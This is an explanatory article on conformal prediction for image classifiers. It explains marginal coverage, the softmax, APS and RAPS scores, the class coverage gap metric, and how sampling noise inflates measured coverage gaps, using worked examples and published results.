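# Class coverage gaps and size-stratified coverage as diagnostics for conformal classifiers

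## What does conformal prediction guarantee for a classifier, and what does it leave unguaranteed?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a model's output into a set of possible answers that contains the true answer at a rate the user chooses in advance. For a classifier, which assigns each input to one class from a fixed list, the possible answers are labels. A sharp photograph of a fox squirrel may produce only that label, while a blurred one may produce fox squirrel, marmot and grey fox. This set of labels is called the *prediction set*, and its size is the number of labels in it. *Coverage* is how often prediction sets contain the true label. The user sets a target coverage of 1 − α, where α is the error rate they will accept. A common choice is α = 0.1, for a target of 90%.

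Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, trace conformal prediction to work by Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and their collaborators in the late 1990s. It appeals to machine learning researchers because its target coverage rate holds for any model, including a bad one. But the rate holds on average over all inputs and classes, so coverage can be far below the target for some classes or kinds of input. Researchers mostly use two checks for such failures. The class coverage gap is the average distance between each class's coverage and the target. Size-stratified coverage groups inputs by the size of their prediction sets and computes coverage in each group.

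### From a trained network to a prediction set

Nearly everyone who applies conformal prediction to neural networks uses split conformal prediction, which leaves the trained network unchanged and adds one short computation on held-out data. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives the following recipe.

1. Train the classifier and freeze it. For an input x it outputs softmax probabilities: one number per label, none negative, adding up to 1.
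2. Set aside n labelled examples that played no part in training. These are the *calibration set*.
3. Choose a *score* s(x, y), a number that is large when label y fits input x badly. Compute it for each calibration example at that example's true label, which gives n scores.
4. Sort the n scores and take the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up to a whole number. This is the threshold, q̂.
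5. For a new input, compute the score of every label, and put into the prediction set each label whose score is at or below q̂.

Step 4 is often written as "the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉/n quantile of the scores", where the brackets mean rounding up. With 500 calibration examples and a 90% target, (n + 1)(1 − α) is 450.9, so the threshold is the 451st smallest score, which is at the 90.2% point of the list. This small upward correction accounts for the new example not being in the list. With only eight calibration examples, the threshold would be the ninth smallest of eight scores, which doesn't exist, so it is set to infinity and every label goes into every set.

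### Three scores and one example

Conformal prediction uses the network only through the score, and the choice of score determines which labels each prediction set includes and which inputs get sets that miss the true label. Most work on classifiers uses one of three scores.

The *softmax score* is one minus the probability the network gives the label. It is also called LAC, for "least ambiguous classifier", and THR, for "threshold". Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016) showed in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* that if the probabilities are the true ones, keeping every label above a single probability cut-off, as this score does, gives the smallest average set size of any rule with the same overall coverage.

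*Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* (Romano, Sesia and Candès, 2020) introduced *adaptive prediction sets*, or APS. A classifier that knew the true probabilities could add labels from most to least probable until their total probability reached 90%. With probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it would stop after two labels. A real network's probabilities are not exactly right, so the stopping point has to come from calibration data. APS scores each label by the total probability of all labels ranked at or above it, and replaces 90% with the calibrated threshold q̂.

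*Regularized adaptive prediction sets*, or RAPS, add a penalty to the APS score. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers Using Conformal Prediction*, found that APS sets were much larger than necessary on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The network's probabilities for hundreds of unlikely labels are mostly noise, so their order is close to random. When the true label ranks far down among them, its APS score is very high, and enough such cases raise the threshold for every image. RAPS adds λ for each place a label stands below rank k_reg, a cut-off the user chooses. With λ = 0.1 and k_reg = 2, the third label's score rises by 0.1 and the fourth's by 0.2. On one large network, APS sets averaged 19 labels and RAPS sets averaged 2, with the same 90% coverage.

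A made-up calibration set of nine images is enough to run all three methods. With n = 9 and a 90% target, (n + 1)(1 − α) is exactly 9, so the threshold is the ninth smallest score, which is the largest. RAPS uses λ = 0.1 and k_reg = 2.

| Calibration image | Rank of true label | Probability of true label | Softmax score | APS score | RAPS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
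| 2 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 7 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 1.04 |
| Threshold q̂ | | | 0.89 | 0.97 | 1.04 |

Now a tenth image arrives, and the network splits its probability over five labels.

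| Label | Probability | Softmax score (q̂ = 0.89) | APS score (q̂ = 0.97) | RAPS score (q̂ = 1.04) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fox | 0.50 | 0.50, in | 0.50, in | 0.50, in |
| dog | 0.25 | 0.75, in | 0.75, in | 0.75, in |
| wolf | 0.12 | 0.88, in | 0.87, in | 0.97, in |
| cat | 0.08 | 0.92, out | 0.95, in | 1.15, out |
| bear | 0.05 | 0.95, out | 1.00, out | 1.30, out |

The softmax score and RAPS return three labels and APS returns four. Image 1 was the easiest for the network, yet it has the largest APS score in the calibration set, because its correct label comes first and already brings the running total to 0.97. An even easier image, with 0.98 on its top label, would get an empty set under the plain rule. For this reason, Romano and his co-authors randomise the score by counting only a random fraction of the label's own probability. Angelopoulos and Bates instead change the rule slightly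 so that no set is empty. The softmax score can also produce empty sets when no label reaches the cut-off.

### The marginal guarantee

For any of these scores, and for any other score fixed before calibration, the chance that the prediction set of a new input contains its true label satisfies

1 − α ≤ P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1),

where X is the new input, Y its true label and C(X) its prediction set. Statisticians call this *marginal coverage*: coverage averaged over all inputs and classes.

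The proof ranks the new example's score, computed at its true label, among the n calibration scores. If the new example is drawn in the same way as the calibration examples, its score is equally likely to hold any of the n + 1 places in the sorted list. The set contains the true label exactly when the new score is no larger than the k-th smallest calibration score, which happens with probability k/(n + 1) if no two scores are equal. Because k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, this probability is at least 1 − α, and rounding adds at most 1/(n + 1). With 500 calibration examples and α = 0.1, the probability is 451/501, or about 90.02%.

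The condition "one more draw of the same kind" is formally called *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the n + 1 examples is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution meet it, and so do draws without replacement from a fixed pool. It fails if the calibration images come from one hospital's scanner and the new image from another's. It also fails if some calibration images were in the training set, since the network will usually be too confident on those and their scores will be too low.

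Unlike the lower bound on coverage, the upper bound also requires that the scores have no ties. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of inputs and always gives its answer a probability of exactly 1. Under the softmax score, about 95% of the calibration scores are 0, so the threshold is 0 and coverage is 95% however large the calibration set is. Randomising the score, as in APS and RAPS, breaks such ties.

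Marginal coverage is also an average over calibration sets. The threshold q̂ computed from any one calibration set has a fixed coverage near the target. The textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues gives the distribution of this coverage for independent data without tied scores, which is a Beta distribution with mean 1 − α and variance of about α(1 − α)/(n + 2). For a 90% target, the standard deviation is just under one percentage point with 1,000 calibration examples and about three points with 100.

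The coverage guarantee holds even when the network is poor, but the prediction sets are then large. Angelopoulos and Bates give the extreme example of a score that is random noise, unrelated to the image. Each label, including the correct one, then enters the set with a probability of about 90%, so the guarantee still holds. On ImageNet, the set is a random collection of some 900 of the 1,000 labels.

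### How an average can hide a failure

Suppose 90% of inputs have 95% coverage and the other 10% have 45% coverage. The average is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%, so a 90% coverage guarantee holds. It would also hold if a tenth of the inputs were never covered and the rest always were. In general, any group that makes up a share α or less of the inputs can go entirely uncovered.

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, gives the example of a 5% error rate that is 10% for men and 0% for women, and notes that both groups could object to the 5% figure. He then looked for such gaps in Spambase, a public collection of 4,601 emails labelled as spam or legitimate. With 999 messages for calibration, 1,000 for testing and a 95% target, the prediction sets missed the true label 5.75% of the time on average over eight runs, close to the 5% allowed. But the error rate was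 9.06% on spam and 3.64% on legitimate mail. It also varied with content, from 6.70% on messages with few dollar signs to 2.86% on messages with many.

Imbalance between classes makes this much worse. Sadinle and colleagues describe two classes, one with 95% of the cases and one with 5%. Each case has a single measurement, normally distributed with the same spread in both classes but centred at −1 in the first and +1 in the second. They use the softmax score with the true probabilities, so the model has no error. Setting total coverage to 90% gives about 94% coverage for the common class and about 9% for the rare class. The rare class contributes so little to the average that the sets stay smallest when most of its cases go uncovered.

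Large neural networks show the same pattern without any deliberate imbalance. In *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) ran the standard procedure on 50,000 ImageNet images with a 90% target and got marginal coverage of 89.8%, but coverage was 50.8% for photographs of water jugs and 99.2% for photographs of flamingos.

Ding and colleagues computed *class-conditional coverage* for jugs and flamingos. This is the coverage among inputs whose true label is a given class y, written P(Y ∈ C(X) | Y = y). Meeting the target for every class is a stronger requirement than marginal coverage, but setting a separate threshold for each class (classwise calibration) can guarantee it, at the expense of larger prediction sets.

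*Input-conditional coverage*, often called just "conditional coverage", is coverage at one input x, written P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x). In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain its appeal with the example of a doctor who tells each patient what range of outcomes to expect from a drug. Marginal coverage of 95% lets the doctor be wrong for every patient under 25, provided the statements are right often enough for older patients. A patient wants a statement with a 95% chance of being right for someone with their age, history and symptoms.

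Neither input-conditional nor class-conditional coverage implies the other. Suppose the true label at every input is A with probability 90% and B with probability 10%. The set {A} then has input-conditional coverage of exactly 90% everywhere, but class B has zero coverage. Conversely, a class can reach 90% coverage overall because its clear photographs are always covered, even though its dark ones seldom are. Ding and colleagues note that if a photograph of a dog can only have the label "dog", the photograph determines the label, so for a fixed threshold the coverage at that photograph is either 0 or 1. They consider class-conditional coverage the more natural target in such cases.

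Input-conditional coverage can be uneven even when the network's probabilities are perfect. Suppose there are ten labels. On 80% of inputs, one label has a true probability of 0.98. On the other 20%, the three likeliest labels have probabilities of 0.22, 0.19 and 0.17, and the remaining seven have 0.06 each. At a 90% target, the softmax score keeps every label with a probability of at least 0.17. Easy inputs get one label and 98% coverage, while hard inputs get three labels and 58% coverage, so overall coverage is 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 58% = 90%. The average set has 1.4 labels. Reaching 90% on the hard inputs as well would require nine labels for each and raise the average to 2.6, so the softmax score's sets are small partly because they undercover hard inputs.

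APS avoids this when the probabilities are right, because it adds labels at each input until their total probability is large enough. Romano and colleagues compared it with a single cut-off on the probabilities, using simulated data with ten labels, where they could give each method the true probabilities. In the worst slice of the input space that their search found, APS kept to the 90% coverage target and the single cut-off fell significantly below it. When a random forest estimated the probabilities from data, APS also dropped slightly below the target. So APS approximates input-conditional coverage about as well as the model approximates the true probabilities, and nobody knows in advance how accurate the model is.

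### Why no method can guarantee coverage at every input

Vovk proved that no classification procedure can guarantee coverage at each individual input, whatever the model and data distribution, and still produce useful prediction sets. In *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, Lei and Wasserman (2012) proved that the same guarantee for numerical outcomes makes the prediction intervals infinitely long.

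The result is easy to overstate, and the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues has the cleanest version. It concerns any procedure, conformal or not, that builds prediction sets from n independent examples and has coverage of at least 1 − α at almost every input, for every possible distribution of the data. If the distribution of inputs is *nonatomic*, meaning that no single input has a positive probability of occurring, as with continuous measurements, then for every input x and every label y, the probability that y is in the set at x is at least 1 − α. This includes labels that are absurd for that input. It also holds for easy problems, where a sensible classifier would hardly ever be wrong, so requiring this coverage for every distribution makes the sets useless even on those problems.

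The proof changes the distribution so slightly that a sample will probably not reveal the change. Suppose we have 1,000 examples and a particular photograph x of a dog, which has probability zero under the original distribution. A second distribution equals the first, except that one time in ten million it yields x with the label "teapot". With probability at least 99.99%, a sample of 1,000 examples from the second distribution contains no trace of the change. Under that distribution, x has positive probability and its label is always "teapot", so a procedure that is valid for every distribution must include "teapot" at x at least 90% of the time. Because the samples differ with probability at most 0.01%, the procedure must also include "teapot" at x at least 89.99% of the time under the first distribution. Making the change rarer brings this lower bound arbitrarily close to 90%, so the procedure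 must include "teapot" at least 90% of the time under the first distribution too.

The same is true of every other label. If each of 1,000 labels has at least a 90% chance of being in the set, the expected size of the set is at least 900. Vovk noted that a method can reach this minimum without looking at the input, by returning all 1,000 labels 90% of the time and the empty set otherwise. The random-noise score described above also gives sets that average about 900 labels. Both methods are useless, even though they have 90% coverage at every input.

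Strictly, the theorem doesn't apply to digital images, because an image with finitely many pixels and colour values is one of a finite, if enormous, number of possibilities, some of which have positive probability. The textbook shows that a finite set of inputs allows a real guarantee if each input has its own threshold. That helps when inputs fall into a few dozen types that recur in the calibration data. It doesn't help with photographs, because an input that never appears in the calibration set gets an infinite threshold and hence every label. The theorem's proof also barely changes for photographs. If a photograph has a probability of one in a trillion and the sample size is 1,000, the bound of 90% per label drops by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

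Barber and colleagues asked whether a method could achieve a weaker guarantee than coverage at every input, namely coverage in every group of inputs that makes up at least a share δ of the population. A crude way to achieve this is to run ordinary conformal prediction with a stricter target of 1 − αδ. For 90% coverage in every group of at least a tenth of the population, that means a 99% target for everyone, which makes the sets much larger. Barber and colleagues proved, for numerical outcomes, that no method does essentially better. The guarantee is hard to achieve because it applies to all possible groups, including those made up of the inputs the method gets wrong.

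Coverage can still be guaranteed within groups specified in advance. Lei and Wasserman divided the input space into small regions and required coverage in each, which is feasible because each region has positive probability and so contains repeated observations. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists a more flexible relaxation, in which the difference between actual and target coverage must average to zero when the inputs are weighted by a function h(x). If h is 1 inside a group and 0 outside it, this is ordinary coverage within the group.

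The other approach is to assume something about the data. Lei and Wasserman showed that if the distribution changes smoothly enough from one input to the next, a method can come arbitrarily close to input-conditional coverage as the sample grows. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, which concerns finite samples and arbitrary distributions. For a photograph classifier, however, it is hard to define "smoothly enough" between images, and harder to check that the condition holds.

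So a designer can approximate the desired coverage at each input with a good score and a good model, but then has to measure it on test data. Measuring it is hard for the same reason that guaranteeing it is. Each test image appears only once, and whether its set contains the true label is almost no evidence about the coverage at that image. Estimating coverage therefore requires pooling many images, and the result depends on how they are grouped. The most obvious way is to group them by true class.

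## How is the class coverage gap defined, and what does it show for image classifiers?

Sorting test images by their true class gives one coverage figure per class, which for ImageNet means 1,000 figures. To compare conformal methods by a single number, Ding and colleagues took each class's distance from the target and averaged over the classes. They called the result the average class coverage gap, or CovGap, and many later papers report it:

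CovGap = 100 × (1/K) × Σ_y |ĉ_y − (1 − α)|

Here K is the number of classes, and ĉ_y is the share of test images of class y whose prediction sets contain y. The vertical bars make every distance positive, whether coverage is above or below the target. The factor of 100 puts the result in percentage points. The test images must not have been used for training or calibration.

Suppose a classifier sorts 1,000 test photographs of four animals, with a 90% target.

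| Class | Test images | Sets containing the true label | Coverage | Distance from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 500 | 490 | 98% | 8 |
| cat | 300 | 276 | 92% | 2 |
| fox | 150 | 108 | 72% | 18 |
| wolf | 50 | 26 | 52% | 38 |

The distances add up to 66, so CovGap is 66/4 = 16.5 points. Marginal coverage is 900 out of 1,000, exactly on target, even though almost half of the wolf photographs get a set without "wolf" in it.

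### What goes into the average

CovGap weights the four classes equally, so wolves have a quarter of the weight even though they are 5% of the photographs. Marginal coverage weights the same class coverages by frequency: 0.5 × 98% + 0.3 × 92% + 0.15 × 72% + 0.05 × 52% = 90%. Bhattacharyya, Ding and Barber (2026), in *Conformal prediction with macro-coverage guarantees*, point out that this puts most of the weight on frequent classes. Weighting the distances in the table by frequency too reduces the gap from 16.5 points to 9.2.

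The right weights depend on what the user wants to know. Frequency weights describe coverage for a typical input, while equal weights make more sense when a rare class is the one that matters. Ding and colleagues open their paper with an example of the second case, a system that reads CT scans of the head. Its prediction sets contain the right diagnosis 90% of the time, but they only list common and fairly harmless conditions such as concussion, and never a bleed inside the skull.

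CovGap also counts overcoverage as an error, so the dogs' 98% coverage adds 8 points to the sum. This matters because a method can always remove undercoverage by returning enormous sets. A classifier that returned every label for every image would have 100% coverage in every class, so it would get a perfect score on a measure of undercoverage alone, but its CovGap would be 10 points. Liu, Huang and Ong (2025) came close to this in *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification* when they gave each class its own threshold on a very imbalanced version of ImageNet. The sets averaged 944 of the 1,000 labels, and CovGap was 10.0.

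Lavi, Shapira and Rappoport (2026), in *Cluster Frequency Conformal Prediction for Local Coverage*, reasonably object that CovGap penalises methods merely for having higher marginal coverage. With a 90% target, a method that covers every class 95% of the time has a CovGap of 5 points, the same as a method that covers half of the classes 95% of the time and the other half 85%. Most users would prefer the first method, unless its sets are much larger. CovGap is therefore hard to interpret without the average set size, and Ding and colleagues report both.

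Let U be the average shortfall across classes, counting zero for classes at or above the target, and let O be the average excess, counted in the same way. Then CovGap is O + U, and O − U is the unweighted average of the class coverages minus the target. If all classes are equally common and marginal coverage is on target, O and U are equal, so half of CovGap is undercoverage. A gap of 5 points then means that the average shortfall is 2.5 points. Under the same conditions, with a 90% target, CovGap is largest when a tenth of the classes have no coverage and the rest have 100%. That gives 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 10 = 18 points, so a gap of 5 is more than a quarter of the maximum.

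CovGap's most serious weakness is that it is an average. Suppose two classifiers each have 90% marginal coverage over 100 equally common classes. One covers 50 classes at 95% and 50 at 85%. The other covers 70 classes at 90%, 25 at 100% and 5 at 40%. Both have a CovGap of 5 points, but only the second has classes with coverage too low to rely on.

### Other summaries of the same class coverages

Several other summaries can be computed from the same list of class coverages. In the table below, p_y is the share of test images in class y, and the last column shows each formula's value for the four animals.

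| Summary | Formula | Four animals |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest class coverage | min_y ĉ_y | 52% |
| Share of classes at least 10 points under target | share of classes with ĉ_y ≤ 1 − α − 0.1 | 50% |
| Undercoverage only | (1/K) × Σ_y max(0, 1 − α − ĉ_y) | 14 points |
| Undercoverage weighted by frequency | Σ_y p_y × max(0, 1 − α − ĉ_y) | 4.6 points |
| Macro-coverage | (1/K) × Σ_y ĉ_y | 78.5% |

The lowest class coverage complements CovGap by showing how poorly the worst class is covered, which an average can hide. *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?* (Fillioux, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2024) and *Localized Conformal Prediction for Image Classification with Vision-Language Models* (2026) report both metrics, calling the minimum MCCC, for minimum class-conditional coverage. However, MCCC depends on a single class, and so perhaps on only a few dozen test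 images. With 1,000 classes, at least one will probably have low measured coverage by chance.

The share of classes at least 10 points under target is less sensitive to one unlucky class and shows how many classes have a serious problem. Ding and colleagues found that it mostly rose and fell with CovGap in their experiments but was much noisier. It also can't detect oversized sets, and it depends heavily on the cut-off. Lavi and colleagues count the share of classes that reach the full 90%, and with standard calibration on ImageNet they got 49.9% for the softmax score, 55.3% for RAPS and 65.5% for APS. A share near half is not necessarily alarming, because a class at 89.9% counts as a miss, and if every class had a true coverage of exactly 90%, roughly half of them would still measure below it by chance.

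*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) uses the undercoverage-only average, along with the share of classes whose coverage is 50% or less. Lavi and colleagues prefer to weight undercoverage by class frequency. For the four animals, weighting reduces the figure from 14 points to 4.6, because foxes and wolves together make up only a fifth of the photographs. The weighted figure fairly describes the average user's experience, but it would mislead someone who mainly photographs wolves.

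Unlike the others, macro-coverage lets errors in different classes cancel. If half of the classes have 100% coverage and half have 80%, macro-coverage matches the 90% target, while CovGap is 10 points. Macro-coverage is therefore more useful as a goal for calibration than as a test for failures. Bhattacharyya and colleagues generalise it to any set of weights, such as extra weight on the rarest classes, or equal weight on each genus of plants instead of each species.

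In *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores*, Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025) apply the CovGap formula to groups of any kind, not only classes. On Fitzpatrick 17k, a collection of clinical photographs of 114 skin conditions, standard calibration gave a gap of 1.9 points across skin types and 7.7 points across conditions. The skin-type groups are much larger, so chance inflates their gap less, but the comparison still shows that a small gap for one grouping does not imply a small gap for another.

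### Why one threshold covers classes unequally

In the ImageNet case study by Ding and colleagues, coverage is 50.8% for water jugs, 39.2 points below the 90% target, and 99.2% for flamingos, 9.2 points above it. The shortfall for water jugs adds only 0.04 points to the average gap over 1,000 classes.

These differences arise because standard calibration chooses the threshold q̂ from the scores of all classes together. A class's coverage is the share of its images whose true-label score is at or below q̂, and that share can vary from class to class.

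With the softmax score, for instance, a threshold of 0.8 keeps every label with a predicted probability of at least 0.2. Few animals look like a flamingo, so the correct label is kept for almost every flamingo photograph. ImageNet has separate classes for pitchers, whiskey jugs and water bottles, and a network that divides its probability among them will often give "water jug" less than 0.2. Ding and colleagues don't say which score they used in the case study, but any score can produce the same effect if its values tend to be higher for jugs than for flamingos.

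A bound in the same paper relates differences in coverage to differences between the classes' scores. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between two classes, which is the largest difference, at any threshold, between the shares of their scores at or below that threshold. If no two classes are more than ε apart, the coverage of every class is within ε of the coverage of the pool. This holds because the pooled scores are a mixture of the classes' scores, so no class can be further from the mixture than it is from the most distant other class. Ding and colleagues use the bound for groups of similar classes that share a threshold, but it also covers standard calibration, where all classes are in one group. Flamingos and water jugs had coverages 48.4 points apart at a single threshold, so the distance between their scores on that test data was at least 0.484 on a scale from 0 to 1.

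More calibration data won't close the gap. A larger calibration set gives a more precise estimate of q̂, but q̂ is still one threshold for classes that need different ones. In the ImageNet experiments, CovGap for the softmax score was 5.2 points with an average of 10 calibration images per class and the same with 75.

### How the gap depends on the score

Those experiments, published in 2023, tested the three scores on four image datasets. For ImageNet, Ding and colleagues took a network pretrained on the images without their labels and trained a single layer on top of it with a tenth of the labelled training images. For the other three datasets, they fine-tuned a ResNet-50, a standard image network. They aimed to keep at least 250 images per class for measuring coverage, and averaged the results over ten random splits into calibration and test images. The table gives CovGap and average set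 size under standard calibration with an average of 10 calibration images per class.

| Images | Classes | Accuracy | Softmax score | APS | RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 78% | 5.2 points, 1.9 labels | 2.6 points, 25.9 labels | 3.0 points, 5.2 labels |
| Places365 (scenes) | 365 | 52% | 4.5 points, 6.9 labels | 3.3 points, 10.8 labels | 3.8 points, 7.9 labels |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 100 | 60% | 4.0 points, 8.1 labels | 3.7 points, 11.2 labels | 4.7 points, 8.6 labels |
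| iNaturalist (wildlife, by family) | over 600 | 69% | 7.0 points, 3.1 labels | 4.3 points, 8.3 labels | 5.1 points, 5.1 labels |

On ImageNet, changing from the softmax score to APS halves the gap with the same network, calibration images and coverage target, but the sets contain almost 14 times as many labels. RAPS keeps most of the improvement with about five labels per set. On CIFAR-100, however, RAPS has a larger gap and larger sets than the softmax score. Ding and colleagues used the same RAPS settings on every dataset (λ = 0.01 and k_reg = 5), which earlier work had found to suit ImageNet. They suspect that tuning the settings separately for each dataset would give smaller sets.

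The softmax score has its largest gap on iNaturalist, the only one of the four datasets with strongly imbalanced classes. Its rarest 5% of classes have only 12% of the images they would have if all classes were the same size. Liu and colleagues also found that, on imbalanced data, coverage is above the target for frequent classes and below it for rare ones. A likely reason, suggested by Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, is that a classifier consistently gives rare classes probabilities near zero, even for images that belong to them, so the softmax scores of their true labels cluster near 1.

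The choice of score alone can change the gap. Suppose there are 20 equally common classes and a network whose probabilities are exactly right. For each photograph from the 15 easy classes, the network gives one label a probability of 0.95 and spreads the remaining 0.05 over the other 14 easy classes. The other five classes are kinds of vessel that look alike. For each vessel photograph, the network gives the five vessel labels probabilities of 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, with each vessel taking each place equally often.

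At a 90% target, the softmax score keeps labels with a probability of at least 0.20. Easy photographs get one label and 95% coverage. Vessel photographs get three labels and 0.30 + 0.25 + 0.20 = 75% coverage. Overall coverage is 0.75 × 95% + 0.25 × 75% = 90%, which meets the target, but all five vessel classes are 15 points below it and CovGap is 7.5 points. Randomised APS, with a threshold of 0.9, adds a fourth label to each vessel photograph, which raises coverage there to exactly 90%. It also lowers coverage of the easy classes to 90% by returning an empty set for about one easy photograph in 20. CovGap falls to zero, and the average set grows from 1.5 labels to 1.7.

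APS does better because its running total of probabilities rises quickly when the network is confident and slowly when it isn't, so hard images get larger sets, as *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) explains. If some classes have more hard images than others, the larger sets go mostly to those classes.

Real networks don't have exact probabilities, so APS still leaves a gap of 2.6 points on ImageNet. Much of its advantage also seems to depend on its very large sets. Kaur and colleagues made the sets smaller with a version of APS that leaves out the label's own probability. On ImageNet, they got 4.3 labels per set and a class gap of 7.2 points. Their network and test images were different, so the results aren't strictly comparable, but 2.6 points shouldn't be treated as a property of APS in general.

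The penalty in RAPS lowers coverage of hard classes in a similar way. With λ = 0.01 and k_reg = 5, a true label ranked 25th has 0.2 added to its score, which is often enough to keep it out of the set. Fillioux and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100 with 17 pretrained networks. For each network, they found the class with the lowest coverage under RAPS and compared it with the same class's coverage under APS. APS covered the class better, by a larger margin for the less accurate networks, whose true labels more often rank far down the list.

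## How much of a measured coverage gap is sampling noise?

Each of these class coverages is measured on a limited number of test images, so each is off by some amount. These errors mostly cancel in marginal coverage but not in CovGap, which takes the absolute value of each class's distance from the target before averaging. If one class is 4 points too high by chance and another is 4 points too low, each adds 4 points to the sum. CovGap is therefore above zero even for a predictor whose true coverage is exactly 90% in every class. Its value for such a predictor is its *noise floor*.

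### The noise floor of the average gap

A predictor with exactly 90% coverage in every class still has an expected CovGap of 6.97 points when tested on 10 images per class. Measured coverage in a class exceeds 90% only if all ten prediction sets contain the true label, which happens with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 34.9%. The excess is then 10 points, so the average excess is 3.49 points. Measured coverage averages 90%, so the average shortfall is also 3.49 points, and together they give the expected gap. Testing more classes makes CovGap vary less around this figure but doesn't lower its expected value.

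For m test images per class and a true coverage of p, the number of covered images N follows a binomial distribution, and the expected distance is

E|ĉ − p| = 2(1 − p) × (ν/m) × P(N = ν),

where ν is the smallest whole number above mp. With m = 10 and p = 0.9, ν is 10 and the formula gives 6.97 points again. For larger m it is close to 0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/m), which at 90% coverage is about 24/√m points. Halving the floor therefore takes four times as many images.

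The table gives the floor for several test set sizes and shows how sampling noise affects two other summaries when every class has exactly 90% coverage.

| Test images per class | Expected CovGap | Classes measuring 80% or less | Lowest of 1,000 classes (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.0 points | 26% | 50% |
| 25 | 4.9 points | 10% | 68% |
| 50 | 3.3 points | 2.5% | 74% |
| 100 | 2.4 points | 0.2% | 79% |
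| 250 | 1.5 points | almost none | 84% |

Many published gaps are between 3 and 5 points, which sampling noise alone can produce when there are few test images per class. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class. If half of them were used for calibration, noise alone would produce a gap of 4.9 points, which is about what Ding and colleagues measured for the softmax score (5.2) and well above what they measured for APS (2.6). They judged 50 images per class too few and took their test images from ImageNet's much larger training set instead. With several hundred test images per class, noise alone would produce a gap below 1 point, so both of their measured gaps are almost entirely real. Their other three datasets have at least about 250 test images per class, which keeps the gap from noise at or below about 1.5 points.

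If the true deviations and the measurement errors both roughly follow a bell curve across classes, the square of the measured gap is about the square of the true gap plus the square of the gap that noise alone would produce. With 25 test images per class, a true gap of 5.2 points would measure about 7.1, and a true gap of 2.6 would measure about 5.5. APS halves the true gap, but on that test set the measured gap would fall by less than a quarter.

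Sampling noise is worst on long-tailed datasets, in which a few classes have most of the images. Liu and colleagues tested on two long-tailed versions of ImageNet, one with 8,442 test images for the 1,000 classes (about eight per class) and one with 2,453 (about two and a half per class). A predictor with exactly 90% coverage in every class would have an expected CovGap of at least 8 points on the larger test set and at least 15 on the smaller. Liu and colleagues reduced the CovGap for APS from 19.0 to 15.9 points by changing the conformal score. The predictor with exact coverage would have at least half the CovGap of their improved method on the larger test set and nearly the same CovGap on the smaller.

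With so few images per class, overcoverage can lower CovGap. Returning every label always gives a CovGap of 10 points, while a predictor with exactly 90% coverage has an expected CovGap of 16.2 points with two images per class, since each class's measured coverage can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Returning every label gives the lower expected CovGap whenever classes have six images or fewer. This fits the CovGap of 10.0 that Liu and colleagues got with classwise thresholds.

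Sampling noise also affects coverage gaps measured over groups other than classes, such as inputs with the same prediction set size. Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, simulated data with eight input features and compared two predictors on 1,500 test points. One had exactly 90% coverage at every input, and the other was off by 9.8 points on average. They grouped similar inputs together and measured a CovGap of 1.4 points for the first predictor and 1.6 for the second. Nearly all of both gaps was noise. The grouping hid the second predictor's errors because each group mixed overcovered and undercovered inputs.

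### The noise floor of the worst class

Chance distorts a minimum more than an average. If 1,000 classes each have 25 test images and exactly 90% true coverage, there is about an 82% probability that the class with the lowest measured coverage has eight or nine misses, which puts its measured coverage at 68% or 64%.

Braun and colleagues argue that the lowest measured class coverage in a test set has an expected value below 90%, even though any fixed class has an expected measured coverage of 90%. The lowest value is never higher than the fixed class's, and it is usually lower because the worst class varies from sample to sample. The gap grows with the number of classes or regions searched, so searches for the worst slice of the input space have the same bias.

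Lavi and colleagues report the maximum coverage error, which is how far the worst class falls below the target. This metric has the same bias, and so does the share of severely undercovered classes, meaning those at least 10 points under target. With 10 test images per class, about a quarter of classes whose true coverage equals the target would count as severely undercovered.

Some measured coverages are too low for chance to explain. One is the 50.8% for water jugs on ImageNet, even though Ding and colleagues presumably chose this class from among 1,000 because its coverage was so low. If all 1,000 classes had true coverage of 90%, the probability that any would have measured coverage of 52% or less is about 0.15% with 25 test images per class and negligible with 50.

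### The calibration set is a sample too

A different random calibration set would have given a different threshold. This matters little for standard calibration with the roughly 1,000 examples that Angelopoulos and Bates recommend, but with classwise calibration a threshold may depend on very few images.

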